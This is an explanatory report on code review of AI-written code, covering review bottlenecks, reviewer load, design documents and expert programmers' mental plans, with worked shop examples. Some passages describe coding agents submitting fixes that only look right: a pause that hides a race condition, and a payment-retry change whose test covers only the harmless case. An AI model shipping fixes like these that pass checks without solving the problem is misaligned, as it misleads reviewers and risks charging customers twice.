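# Software design skill as the limit on reviewing AI-written code, and the role of design documents

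## What is being claimed, and what are design, review and design documents?

Software design is the choice of a program's parts, what each part is responsible for, and how the parts depend on one another. Code review is reading and approving a proposed code change before it joins the shared program. Coding agents now do much of the coding that happens between design and review. These are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files and run tests with little step-by-step direction. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman describe a Microsoft project in which seven part-time engineers built a consumer-ready preview in ten weeks, with more than 110,000 lines of code, 98% of them AI-generated. The engineers set the goals, checked the results and fitted the pieces into one system.

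Some researchers and practitioners conclude that design knowledge has become more valuable, because whoever approves an AI agent's code has to recognise bad design. Some also say that teams should write down their designs more carefully than before. How far these claims are right depends partly on what "design" covers, which is easiest to see in a very small program.

### Two programs that behave alike

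Suppose an online shop charges 20% sales tax. Its program needs the taxed price on the basket page, at the checkout and when a customer returns something. One version of the program repeats the sum each time:

```python
def basket_total(price):
    return price * 1.20

def checkout_total(price):
    return price * 1.20

def refund_due(price):
    return price * 1.20
```

Another version does the sum in one place and refers to it:

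```python
def with_tax(price):
    return price * 1.20

def basket_total(price):
    return with_tax(price)

def checkout_total(price):
    return with_tax(price)

def refund_due(price):
    return with_tax(price)
```

Both versions give the same answer for every price, so any test of those answers that passes on one will pass on the other. But if the tax rises to 22%, somebody has to find and change three lines in the first version, and if they miss the one for the basket, the shop will advertise one price and charge another. The second version needs only one edit, so most engineers would call it the better design.

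The second version still has a fault, which its tidiness helps to hide. A customer who bought a 100-euro item last month paid 120 euros. If she returns it after the tax rise, the code refunds her 122. A refund should match what the customer paid, so the shop should record the tax with each sale and refund that amount. The code gives the right refund on the day a reviewer reads it, so to find the fault the reviewer has to ask what is likely to change later and which parts should change together.

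Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a program into modules. The conventional division made each processing step a module. The unconventional one built each module around a decision that might change and hid that decision from the rest of the program. Parnas showed that the unconventional division made the program distinctly easier to change and understand.

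Larger systems raise larger design questions. According to teaching material from Aalto University's *Designing Solutions with AI Assistance*, the questions in small systems concern the number of functions and the flow of data, while those in large systems concern modules, interfaces and storage choices. Verraes (2026), in *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, similarly separates low-level design (naming, duplication, dead code, tangled responsibilities) from high-level design. By high-level design he mainly means a clear model of the business that the software serves, the vocabulary for it, and the boundaries within which that vocabulary holds. In the shop, the repeated 1.20 is a low-level fault that an ordinary checking tool could flag. The refund rule is high-level because getting it right requires knowing what a refund is.

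Verraes was reporting on an invitation-only retreat of about 60 software practitioners, who disagreed about how much low-level design still matters. Some argued that tidy code is for human readers, and that agents make changes so easy that tidiness is no longer worth the effort. Others replied that agents also work better on well-structured code, and that they copy whatever bad patterns they find in existing code. Verraes thinks low-level quality probably still matters but that tools can take care of it, while high-level design stays with people. If he is right, the design knowledge a reviewer needs is mostly high-level, as in the refund example.

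### What code review is for

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposed change shown as the lines added and removed. One or more colleagues read it, comment, ask for corrections and approve it. The practice grew out of the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s and 1980s, but reviewers now work separately and in their own time.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli studied code review at Microsoft by observing, interviewing and surveying developers and managers, and by sorting hundreds of review comments by hand. The main reason people gave for reviewing was to find defects, but the comments were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of one another's work and turned up alternative solutions. The researchers concluded that understanding the code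 and the change is the key part of reviewing.

Two years later, in 2015, three of the company's tool builders, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and fewer still to one serious enough to block the change. At least half of the comments concerned long-term maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand, correct and extend the code later. Reviewers at one very large company were therefore already writing mostly about matters close to design well before coding agents.

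The figure only approximates the share of review comments about design, because maintainability includes unclear names and missing code comments as well as how a program is divided into parts. The report is a two-page summary of a talk and does not break the category down. The figure also counts every review comment equally, though one that stops a data leak may be worth more than fifty about names.

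In the same report, the developers who wrote the changes judged only 33% of review comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase before. The share rose to about 67% by a reviewer's third review of the same part, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. Three reviews are too few to make anyone a better designer, so the improvement came from getting to know that code. At least part of what makes a good reviewer is therefore knowledge of the particular code, which people pick up quickly.

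*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a 2026 comparison of AI and human code reviewers, found that AI reviewers concentrated on defects and code improvements. Human reviewers also asked questions to clarify the intent behind a design, and 4–6% of their comments passed on project knowledge, for example by pointing the author to an existing file.

### Design documents

A design document, usually written before the code, states the problem, the chosen design, the rejected alternatives and the reasons. A smaller related document, the architecture decision record, is a dated note of one design decision, its context and its consequences. Another, the context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds instructions that coding agents read when they work in a repository.

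One line would be enough for the shop's design: a refund returns the amount the customer paid, whatever the current tax rate. A reviewer who had read that line could reject the second program without having to foresee the problem. A written design can therefore supply some of the knowledge a reviewer would otherwise need, but someone with that knowledge has to write it first.

Plenty of good software has grown without design documents. Optimized by Otto's *Should developers always just write code and never design documents?* gives the example of Linux. Its developers built some 35 million lines in small steps of running code, arguing over patches on mailing lists for 30 years. The writer still thinks open-source projects need more design documents than they produce. Linux also shows that the reasons for design decisions can survive outside a formal document if people argue in writing and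 somebody keeps the archive.

### The argument

The best-known statement of the case is "AI Tools Make Design Skills More Important than Ever", a column by Mary Shaw, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks of Carnegie Mellon University. It appeared in the March–April 2026 issue of *IEEE Software*, a magazine for software professionals. Shaw is one of the founders of software architecture as a field. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who once served with her on a US presidential advisory committee, has quoted and discussed the column at length.

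Shaw, Hilton and Fairbanks hold that as AI tools take over routine programming, the developer's job becomes supervision, and success will depend on "reading, critiquing, and modifying code rather than writing programs". They divide supervision into five tasks, which Wladawsky-Berger reproduces: specifying what is wanted, determining whether the code does it, judging the code's quality, repairing defects, and deciding whether the specification described what the developer intended. They add a short pessimistic remark to each, for example that the code's quality is often poor. The refund fault belongs to the last task, because the second program implements "give back the price plus tax" exactly. They compare a developer without these skills to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who can start the magic but cannot control it.

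This is a reasoned opinion from experienced teachers, who want students to learn from excellent existing programs. Their pessimistic remarks about the tools are judgements, and they give no measurements to support them. The column also goes further than Kang and Shaw (2024), who argued only that AI would not make software engineering irrelevant, because the discipline covers far more than programming (*tl;dr: Chill, y'all*). Staron and Abrahao (2026) have since reached a view similar to the 2026 column's in *Toward Design and Architecture-Level Intelligence*, where they distinguish professional software from casual AI coding by the engineer's skill and craftsmanship.

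The argument runs together three propositions that can be true or false separately:

1. Review is now scarcer than writing.
2. Good review depends on design knowledge that the reviewer gained beforehand.
3. Written design is worth more when a machine does the implementation.

The case for scarcity starts with speed. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, points out in the essay *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay Wladawsky-Berger also summarises, say the remaining limits are deciding what to build, verifying what the team delivers, and understanding the system well enough to do either.

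*The End of Code Review* (2026) agrees that human review will become the bottleneck for teams that keep it, but concludes that they should drop it because agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. Scarcity makes human judgement expensive, but whether it is worth the expense depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. The case for design knowledge therefore depends on how much it improves that judgement.

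Russinovich and Hanselman give an example of such knowledge at work. An agent tried to fix a crash by adding a short pause to the code. The crash came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen to run in a particular order. A pause can make such a crash rarer, or stop it from appearing in tests, without removing the cause. An engineer who knew how the program coordinated its operations recognized this, and when challenged, the agent said its reasoning was flawed. Russinovich and Hanselman think a beginner might well have accepted the fix. The anecdote is telling, and they say they have dozens like it, but they did not show the same change to beginners and experts and count who approved it.

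Many practitioners share their view. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, drew a sample of 3,100, and used a language model to label the opinions in them. They then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 67 cause-and-effect relationships. One of its central ideas is surface plausibility, meaning that AI-written code looks clean and conventional, so reviewers read it less closely. Another is that reviewing skill grows out of coding skill. As one practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Agarwal and colleagues present the map, which records the beliefs of people who write about code review, as a theory for others to test. They warn that some of the texts may themselves be AI-written.

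The third proposition rests on the reviewer having no author to question. A reviewer puzzled by a colleague's code could ask why it was written that way, but Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners complaining that with agent-written code there is no one to ask, so they have to reconstruct the intention from the code itself. Osmani is more hopeful, because agents do produce reasoning as they work, though teams mostly throw it away. A log of what the agent tried and ruled out would recover much of what is lost, but an agent's reasons concern how to carry out a task, and a reviewer also needs to know whether anyone should have set the task. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, calls this kind of loss intent debt, which builds up when nobody properly records the goals and constraints behind a system. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that she distinguishes it from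 technical debt, which is in the code and makes it hard to change, and cognitive debt, which is a team's fading understanding of its own system.

Shaw, Hilton and Fairbanks only partly support this third proposition. They insist that a developer must know precisely what to ask for, but a developer can know that, type it into a prompt and keep no record. The case for documents also depends on someone needing the reasons later, whether a reviewer, a new colleague or the next agent.

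Many writers add to these three the worry that if people learn design largely by designing and writing programs, and agents now do the writing, reviewers may gradually lose the design knowledge they need. Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which hurried reviews teach the reviewer less and so make the next review worse. *Reframing Software Architecture and Design Skills* (2026), a paper by software architecture researchers, raises the problem for both juniors who never get hands-on experience and senior architects who rely on AI without critical reflection. This worry matters only if good review needs such knowledge. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, a survey published in November 2026, casts some doubt on that. Based on engineers' answers about how far they trust AI-written code, it suggests that reading code may itself be losing importance.

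## Has reviewing code become the limit on software work?

Whether reviewing code has become a tighter limit than writing it depends on how much code arrives, how fast people can read it, and how many people know enough to judge it. In a hypothetical team, six engineers write 1,200 lines a day between them and review one another's work at 300 lines an hour, so reviewing takes four hours a day in all, or 40 minutes each. When they start using coding agents, output triples to 3,600 lines a day. Reading slows to 200 lines an hour, because nobody on the team wrote the code and each reviewer has to work out what it is for. Reviewing now takes 18 hours a day in all, or three hours each.

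Six people can manage 18 hours of code review a day between them, particularly as agents now do most of the typing. If only two of the six know the system well enough to judge changes to it, each has nine hours of reading to do in an eight-hour day. The team then leaves 400 lines unread each day, and the backlog reaches 8,000 lines after 20 working days. A team's limit therefore depends heavily on how many of its members can review well.

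Changes wait longer for review well before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest textbook model, where changes arrive at random and one person reviews them, a change waits on average *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of a review, where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If reviews last an hour and fill half the reviewer's time, a change waits one hour. At 90% it waits nine hours, and at 95% nineteen. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software delivery by two teams that receive the same volume of AI-written code. The team with spare review capacity delivered changes sooner than before, while the other took at least five times as long as before once its reviewers had no time left.

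### What happened to the queue at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a real review queue. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not cap spending on AI tools.

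Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Across the whole company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Reviewers at this company read less, unlike the invented team, which read everything and let the queue grow. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A person could comment on far more than three a month, so that number probably reflects how much time people gave to reviewing more than how fast they can read.

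Before the surge, one in ten pull requests that got a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests shrank again in 2026, which He and colleagues attribute to the growing number that skipped careful human review.

The company could therefore get around the limit that review imposed, and its output doubled. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss incidents and maintainability. Czerwonka and colleagues found that at least half of review comments at Microsoft concern maintainability, so a company could lose much of what its reviewers contribute and see no change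 in its count of reverted work for a long time.

Broader data also show that teams keep shipping code, but raise more concerns about quality. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), which summarises a year of research by Google's DORA programme on software delivery, reports that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a vendor of engineering analytics, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% longer on review and had 9% more bugs. These teams may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

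### What developers say about keeping up

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited through LinkedIn and the paid-participant site Prolific, and threw out 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent finished implausibly fast.

Respondents mostly check agents' code by reading it themselves, with 63% comparing it to the requirements, 56% inspecting the changed lines and 53% concentrating on understanding the approach. Fewer said they rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). More than half (55%) found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge.

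Of the 202 respondents, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, yet 105 said they carefully review most or all of that code. At least a fifth must have given both answers, so many developers are continuing a practice they think cannot keep up. The 69% measures opinion rather than how much code goes unread. The researchers did not intend the sample to be representative, and about a third of the respondents were freelance or independent.

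About 83% of the same developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. The invented team likewise saves hours on writing code and spends some of them on harder reading.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers in particular in a larger survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. While 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 19% said they did so less often. Those who used AI tools to review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

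The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, which is 15–25% of a 40-hour week. That is a lot of time, but there is room for more if review is what limits a team. Only 34% of those asked had given review more time, while 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request. Managers may influence this. One engineer told the researchers that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and leave reviewing out of the estimate.

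Some of the reviewers' burden is work that authors have skipped. Nearly half the respondents (49%) said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, against 26% who said less often. One interviewee described asking for a reason and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." The remedy that respondents most often put among their top two was for authors to review their own changes before sending them. That shifts some of the reading to someone who at least knows what they asked the AI to do, but it still takes time.

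Some 71% of reviewers also said their reviews had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. By more than two to one, respondents said that authors discussed design with them in advance less often than before. A reviewer may therefore first see the design in the finished code, when it is hardest to change.

Whether review seems slow depends on whether it is compared with generating the code or with writing it by hand. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that reviewing an agent's one-shot implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. If the agent took ten minutes on work that would have taken a person a day, forty minutes of review would be the longest step, but the person would still save most of the day.

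### A theory of what load does to reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues' map of practitioners' beliefs offers an explanation of why reviewers do worse work when they are busy. It links 26 factors, such as review load, review depth and code quality, through 67 relationships. For three of these, practitioners disagree about whether one factor raises or lowers the other. Agarwal and colleagues had three language-model coders label each text, one neutrally, one alert to harm from AI and one alert to benefit, which produced 4,838 labels. They also tried to automate the next step, extracting the causal claims, but got only shallow and repetitive statements.

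The theory relies mainly on review depth, which is the attention a reviewer gives to a change, and reviewer skill, which is the ability to use that attention well. It separates both from efficiency (how quickly a review gets done) and effectiveness (how well it catches problems). An expert and a skimmer may both approve a change in five minutes with the same efficiency but different effectiveness, so a manager can learn very little from a fast merge alone.

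According to the propositions about load, a higher load makes reviewers look less deeply, so they work faster but less effectively. It also lowers their motivation, both directly and by pushing them to spend more of their day reviewing and less of it coding, and less motivated reviewers look less deeply. If these propositions are right, assigning more review hours to handle the load would lower motivation and offset some of the benefit. One practitioner reported feeling more drained after a few hours of reading AI code than after twice as long writing code.

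Nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole, but findings from other studies fit parts of it. At He and colleagues' company, review load doubled and the share of pull requests with a human comment roughly halved, as the first proposition predicts. But the company introduced automated review over the same months, so reviewers may have commented less because a tool had already commented. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before and 53% had less patience and focus for it, which fits the propositions about motivation. Neither study isolates the effect of load. An experiment could do so by giving comparable reviewers the same changes and varying only how many they had to review.

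### Are people scrutinising agents' code more or less?

Agarwal and colleagues turned to theory because their data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, did not give a stable answer. They sampled 3,000 public projects that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and could retrieve 2,860 of them. Oversight improved quickly by one measure, the share of merged agent pull requests that had received no human review. That share fell from more than half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

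That measure counts whether any human took part in the review, and the human may be the developer who ran the agent. The picture changes with the role one assigns to that developer. Averaged across projects over the whole period, merged changes divided like this:

| Humans who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
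| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who ran the agent counts as the author, someone independent reviewed 25.4% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author and the developer as its reviewer, the figure for agent-written changes rises to 65.5%. Whether independent review is becoming less or more common as agents write more of the code therefore depends on who counts as the author.

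Both readings have some merit. The developer did not write the code, so he has to read it as a stranger would, but he did write the request and is likely to check the code against it. In the shop example, a developer who asked for refunds of "the price plus tax" would read the faulty program, see that it did what he had asked, and approve it. For faults of that kind he is reviewing his own work, so the lower figure applies.

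*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub during about seven months of 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues interpret as longer queues followed by briefer reading.

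The researchers considered whether reviewers approved more of the agents' code because they had correctly learned that it was good. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects was falling, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed flat. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, which the researchers took as a sign that habit played a part. But they did not measure the code's quality directly, and the agents were updated during the period. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, so the evidence for habituation is only suggestive.

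Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of their own trend. The two results are compatible, because one concerns how many changes get any review and the other how much attention regular reviewers give to each. A project could easily go from leaving agents' pull requests unreviewed to reviewing all of them briefly. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and most of the improvement in coverage came later.

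Studies also disagree on whether AI-written code gets more discussion in review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agent pull requests drew no review comments, against 37.9% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the pull requests of four out of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although all five agents' work merged faster. These findings could both be true if a few agent pull requests draw very long discussions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written and human-written changes went through the same number of rounds, but the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

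### Limits other than review

Writing code may still be slow in older repositories. He and colleagues found that adopting AI tools raised a developer's pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Developers also spend much of their week on things other than writing and reviewing code. Bowley's *Findings from DX's 2025 report* relays data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, showing that meetings, interruptions, review delays and waits for automated builds took more of developers' time than AI saved. Days full of meetings were the biggest single obstacle. Fixing review delays alone would leave most of these problems in place.

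*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. The paper attributes the smaller gains at later stages to human work that AI output cannot easily replace. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other at all.

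A simplified version of such a model, with one stage and equal weights chosen for illustration, gives a sense of how strong a limit 0.25 implies. If *A* is the AI's output and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1, then

output = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 24%. Making *A* infinite raises it by 26%, so almost all further growth has to come from human effort.

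Review is part of that effort, but so are testing, packaging and deciding that a product is ready, and the estimates do not separate their contributions. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had multiplied in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, in which case better judgement about what to build would help more than faster review. Or people may take time to find them, in which case the limit is neither writing nor reviewing code.

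## Why would judging code take design knowledge?

A reviewer can object only to a fault they notice, and what people notice in code depends partly on what they already know. Suppose an online shop sends each card payment over the network to a payment company. Some of these calls time out, meaning that the shop stops waiting before an answer arrives, and the customer sees an error. Somebody asks a coding agent to retry a payment call that times out, and the agent submits this change:

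```python
def charge_card(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
```

The function tries the charge and returns the result if one arrives. If the call times out, it tries again, and after the third timeout it passes the error on. The agent has also written a passing test in which a stand-in for the payment company times out twice and then accepts the charge.

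### What two reviewers look for

A line-by-line reader checks whether each line does what it appears to do. Python counts from zero, so the attempts are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the loop runs three times. A successful charge ends the function. The function passes the third timeout to the rest of the program, which can then tell the customer. A declined card causes a different error, so the function does not try that card again. Every line passes the check, and the change does exactly what the request asked for.

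A reader with design knowledge asks what the shop actually knows after a timeout. It knows only that no answer came in time, which can happen in three ways:

| What happened to the first call | What the retry does |
|---|---|
| It never reached the payment company | Charges the customer once, as intended |
| The company received it and is still working on it | Charges the customer twice if both calls go through |
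| The company charged the card, but its answer got lost | Charges the customer twice |

The agent's test covers only the first row, because the stand-in never charges anyone before it times out.

Retrying is harmless when an operation is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect however often it runs, as looking up a balance does. Charging a card is not idempotent, so the usual remedy is to create a unique key for the purchase and send it with every attempt. The payment company can then recognise a repeat and return the first result. It is easy to get this wrong by putting the line that creates the key inside the retry loop instead of before it. Every attempt then gets a new key, and the customer isn't protected from duplicate charges.

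The same reader asks what else in the system retries. In this shop, the web server makes up to three attempts to reach the service that contains `charge_card`, and the payment company's calls go through a library that tries each one up to three times. One order could already cause nine calls. The agent's loop sits between those two layers and also makes up to three attempts, so one order can now cause 27. If each call takes ten seconds to time out, the customer could wait four and a half minutes. If the payment company is slow because it is overloaded, the shop's retries make that worse. The pull request shows none of this, because the agent didn't change the other two layers. The reader may also discover that the shop was charging some customers twice before the agent's change.

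Noticing these problems took general knowledge (a retried operation must be safe to repeat, and only one layer should retry) and knowledge of this shop's code (two other layers already retry). Reviewers need the first to know what to look for, and the second to know where to look, or at least to search quickly. A reader who didn't know the most important general rule could have learned it from a sentence in a design document requiring a key on every charge.

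### How experienced programmers read

Psychologists have a theory of why one reader sees the double charge and another does not. It distinguishes two ways of understanding a program. In bottom-up reading, the reader works out what each piece of code does, remembers it and assembles the meaning of the whole from the pieces. In top-down reading, the reader guesses early what the code is for and then looks for signs, called beacons, that the guess is right. For example, two values that swap places inside a loop suggest that the code is sorting something. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activation was lower during top-down reading than during bottom-up reading, which the experimenters interpreted as less effort.

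Reading code top-down requires knowledge to guess from. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich, then at Yale, proposed that experienced programmers remember programming plans without being aware of it. These plans are generic fragments that represent familiar sequences of actions. Experienced programmers also know rules of discourse, the conventions for combining plans into programs. For example, a variable's name should reflect its function, and a program should not test for a condition that can never be true.

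A plan is like a form with blanks. In *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990), Détienne describes the plan for a counter. The counter's purpose is to count how often something happens. It starts at zero, grows by one each time, holds a whole number, and belongs in a loop. A reader who recognises one of these entries recalls the others and expects to find them in the code.

Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time and asked what they learned from each one and what they expected next. When they saw a whole-number variable named `I`, they took it for a counter and expected a loop. When they saw a variable start at 1, they expected a later line to add 1 to it. She recorded 269 inferences of this kind and sorted them into 47 general rules.

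The theory can explain how a reviewer notices something missing from the code. Tracing `charge_card` line by line covers only the code that exists, and no line handles a lost response or supplies a key. A reviewer who knows a plan for retrying payments expects a key and can notice that it is missing. These early studies didn't test plans for network calls, so this example goes beyond their evidence.

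Beginners mostly lack such plans. *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins, Rountree and Rountree, 2003) reviews studies in which novices approached programs line by line, while experts worked with meaningful chunks. Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, concluded from two experiments that novices remember the details of how a program functions and experts remember what it does. According to *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), eye-tracking studies consistently find that novices tend to read code in sequence, while experts move between regions, guided by the program's logic and their own hypotheses. Several of the studies it reviews also found differences in eye movement without differences in speed or accuracy, so reading code the way experts do does not guarantee better understanding.

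### What happens when code breaks convention

To test for plans, Soloway and Ehrlich removed one line from a short program and asked people to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. One of their programs, in Python instead of the original Pascal, looks like this:

```python
for i in range(10):
    # one line is missing here
    if n < 0:
        n = -n
    print(sqrt(n))
```

The test for a negative `n` protects the square root, which does not accept negative numbers. The test is only useful if `n` can be negative, so the missing line probably reads a number typed by the user. A second version of the program sets `n = 0` above the loop. That line would be useless if the user supplied `n`, so it suggests that the program calculates `n` itself, for instance by adding 1 each time, which conflicts with what the test suggests.

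In the 1982 report *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich found that advanced programmers mostly chose to read a number in both versions, while novices did so significantly less often in the version with the misleading line. Advanced programmers were faster than novices on the normal version but significantly slower than them on the misleading one. Novices spent about the same time on both. The misleading line made experienced readers stop and think, as a reviewer should, while novices showed no sign of seeing a problem.

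The larger study of 1984 had novices and advanced programmers fill in missing lines in several programs, each of which had a conventional and an unconventional version. Both versions would run, and in most cases they computed the same values. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming*, reports that the advanced programmers filled in the lines correctly 61% of the time and the novices 48%. The advantage came from the conventional programs, since on the unconventional ones the advanced programmers' accuracy fell to the novices' level. Détienne adds that they tended to put in the conventional line even where the program needed a different one.

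Soloway and Ehrlich then tested only experts, giving them three chances to study a program and write it out from memory. When the program followed convention, the experts recalled more of the lines that carried a plan, and recalled them earlier. This suggests they remembered the program as plans and not simply as text.

These results support the claim that expert readers rely on plans, but they also show how much the readers' skill depends on the author's habits. The experts' lead of thirteen percentage points was modest, and it vanished when the code broke the usual conventions. An expert who fills a gap in such code with what normally goes there makes the same mistake as a reviewer who approves a change because it looks like the usual solution.

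Expert readers can adapt to unusual code, though. Robins and colleagues describe an experiment by Widowski and Eyferth in which people could see a program only one line at a time. Experts read conventional programs in long, infrequent runs and unusual programs in short, frequent ones, while novices read both kinds the same way. If this carries over to code review, experts pay close attention to unusual code and much less to conventional code.

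All of these programs were tiny, and some of the experts may not have been highly skilled. Robins and colleagues point out that some studies of "expert" programmers used graduate students, who were probably only competent or proficient, and that it takes roughly ten years to turn a beginner into an expert. Plans for counters and running totals also belong to low-level design, which Verraes thinks tools can handle. Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments make it plausible, but do not show, that engineers have similar patterns for payments or refunds.

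### Does training in design change what people find?

Davies came closer than Soloway and Ehrlich to testing design knowledge itself. Gilmore and Green had used colour to mark lines of a program that belonged to the same plan, and found that this helped Pascal programmers find faults in plans but did not help Basic programmers. They suspected that Basic hides plans from the reader. Davies noticed that their Pascal programmers were computer science students and their Basic programmers were engineering students. The computer science students had probably studied program design, so the difference might have come from training.

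For his first experiment he recruited 72 students who had all used Basic for at least 18 months. Half were computer science students who had taken a two-term course in structured design, which taught them to break a problem into parts. The course did not teach programming plans or require students to turn their designs into programs. The other half studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no design training.

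Each student looked for faults in short programs based on one that calculates average rainfall. Every program contained two, and Davies told the students so. They had 1.4 minutes to mark the faults and five minutes to correct them. He planted three kinds:

- Surface faults had nothing to do with the program's structure, such as typing `Sun` for `Sum`.
- Control faults sent the program to the wrong line.
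- Plan faults broke a familiar pattern, for example by adding the count of entries to the running total where the new rainfall figure should go.

Some students saw plain programs, some saw programs indented to show the order of execution, and some saw programs coloured to group the lines of each plan.

Design training made almost no difference overall. Trained students found and corrected 56% of the faults, and untrained students 54%. But trained students did better on plan faults and made better use of the colours, while untrained students did better on surface and control faults. Davies concluded that design experience might make a programmer worse at finding certain faults, and might do harm overall if those faults were the more common ones.

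Reviewers today can make this trade more easily, because tools find many of the faults that the trained students missed. An ordinary checker reports a misspelled name immediately, and a test often reveals a jump to the wrong line. But a test that compared the average with a known answer would also have caught Davies's plan faults. The faults in the payment change and the refund rule are harder to catch, because nobody thought to test for them and the existing tests pass.

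The two groups also differed in more than design training, since people who choose computer science may read programs differently from people who choose accountancy. Davies's second experiment partly dealt with this by testing the same students twice. Forty-eight first-year students, all with at least six months of Basic, studied a 30-line program for two minutes and then had five minutes to type it from memory. Half saw a conventional version and half an odd one that started its count at −1 and its total at −99,999. The odd version still worked because these values cancelled out the 99,999 that the user typed to stop the program, which the loop also counted and added.

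At first the two groups recalled the important lines about equally well. Over the next five months all the students continued the same Basic course, and one group also took an optional course in program design. When Davies retested them, the students with design training recalled significantly more of the lines that carried the plans, and the difference between the groups now depended on whether the program was conventional. A separate debugging test showed that the groups did not differ in general ability.

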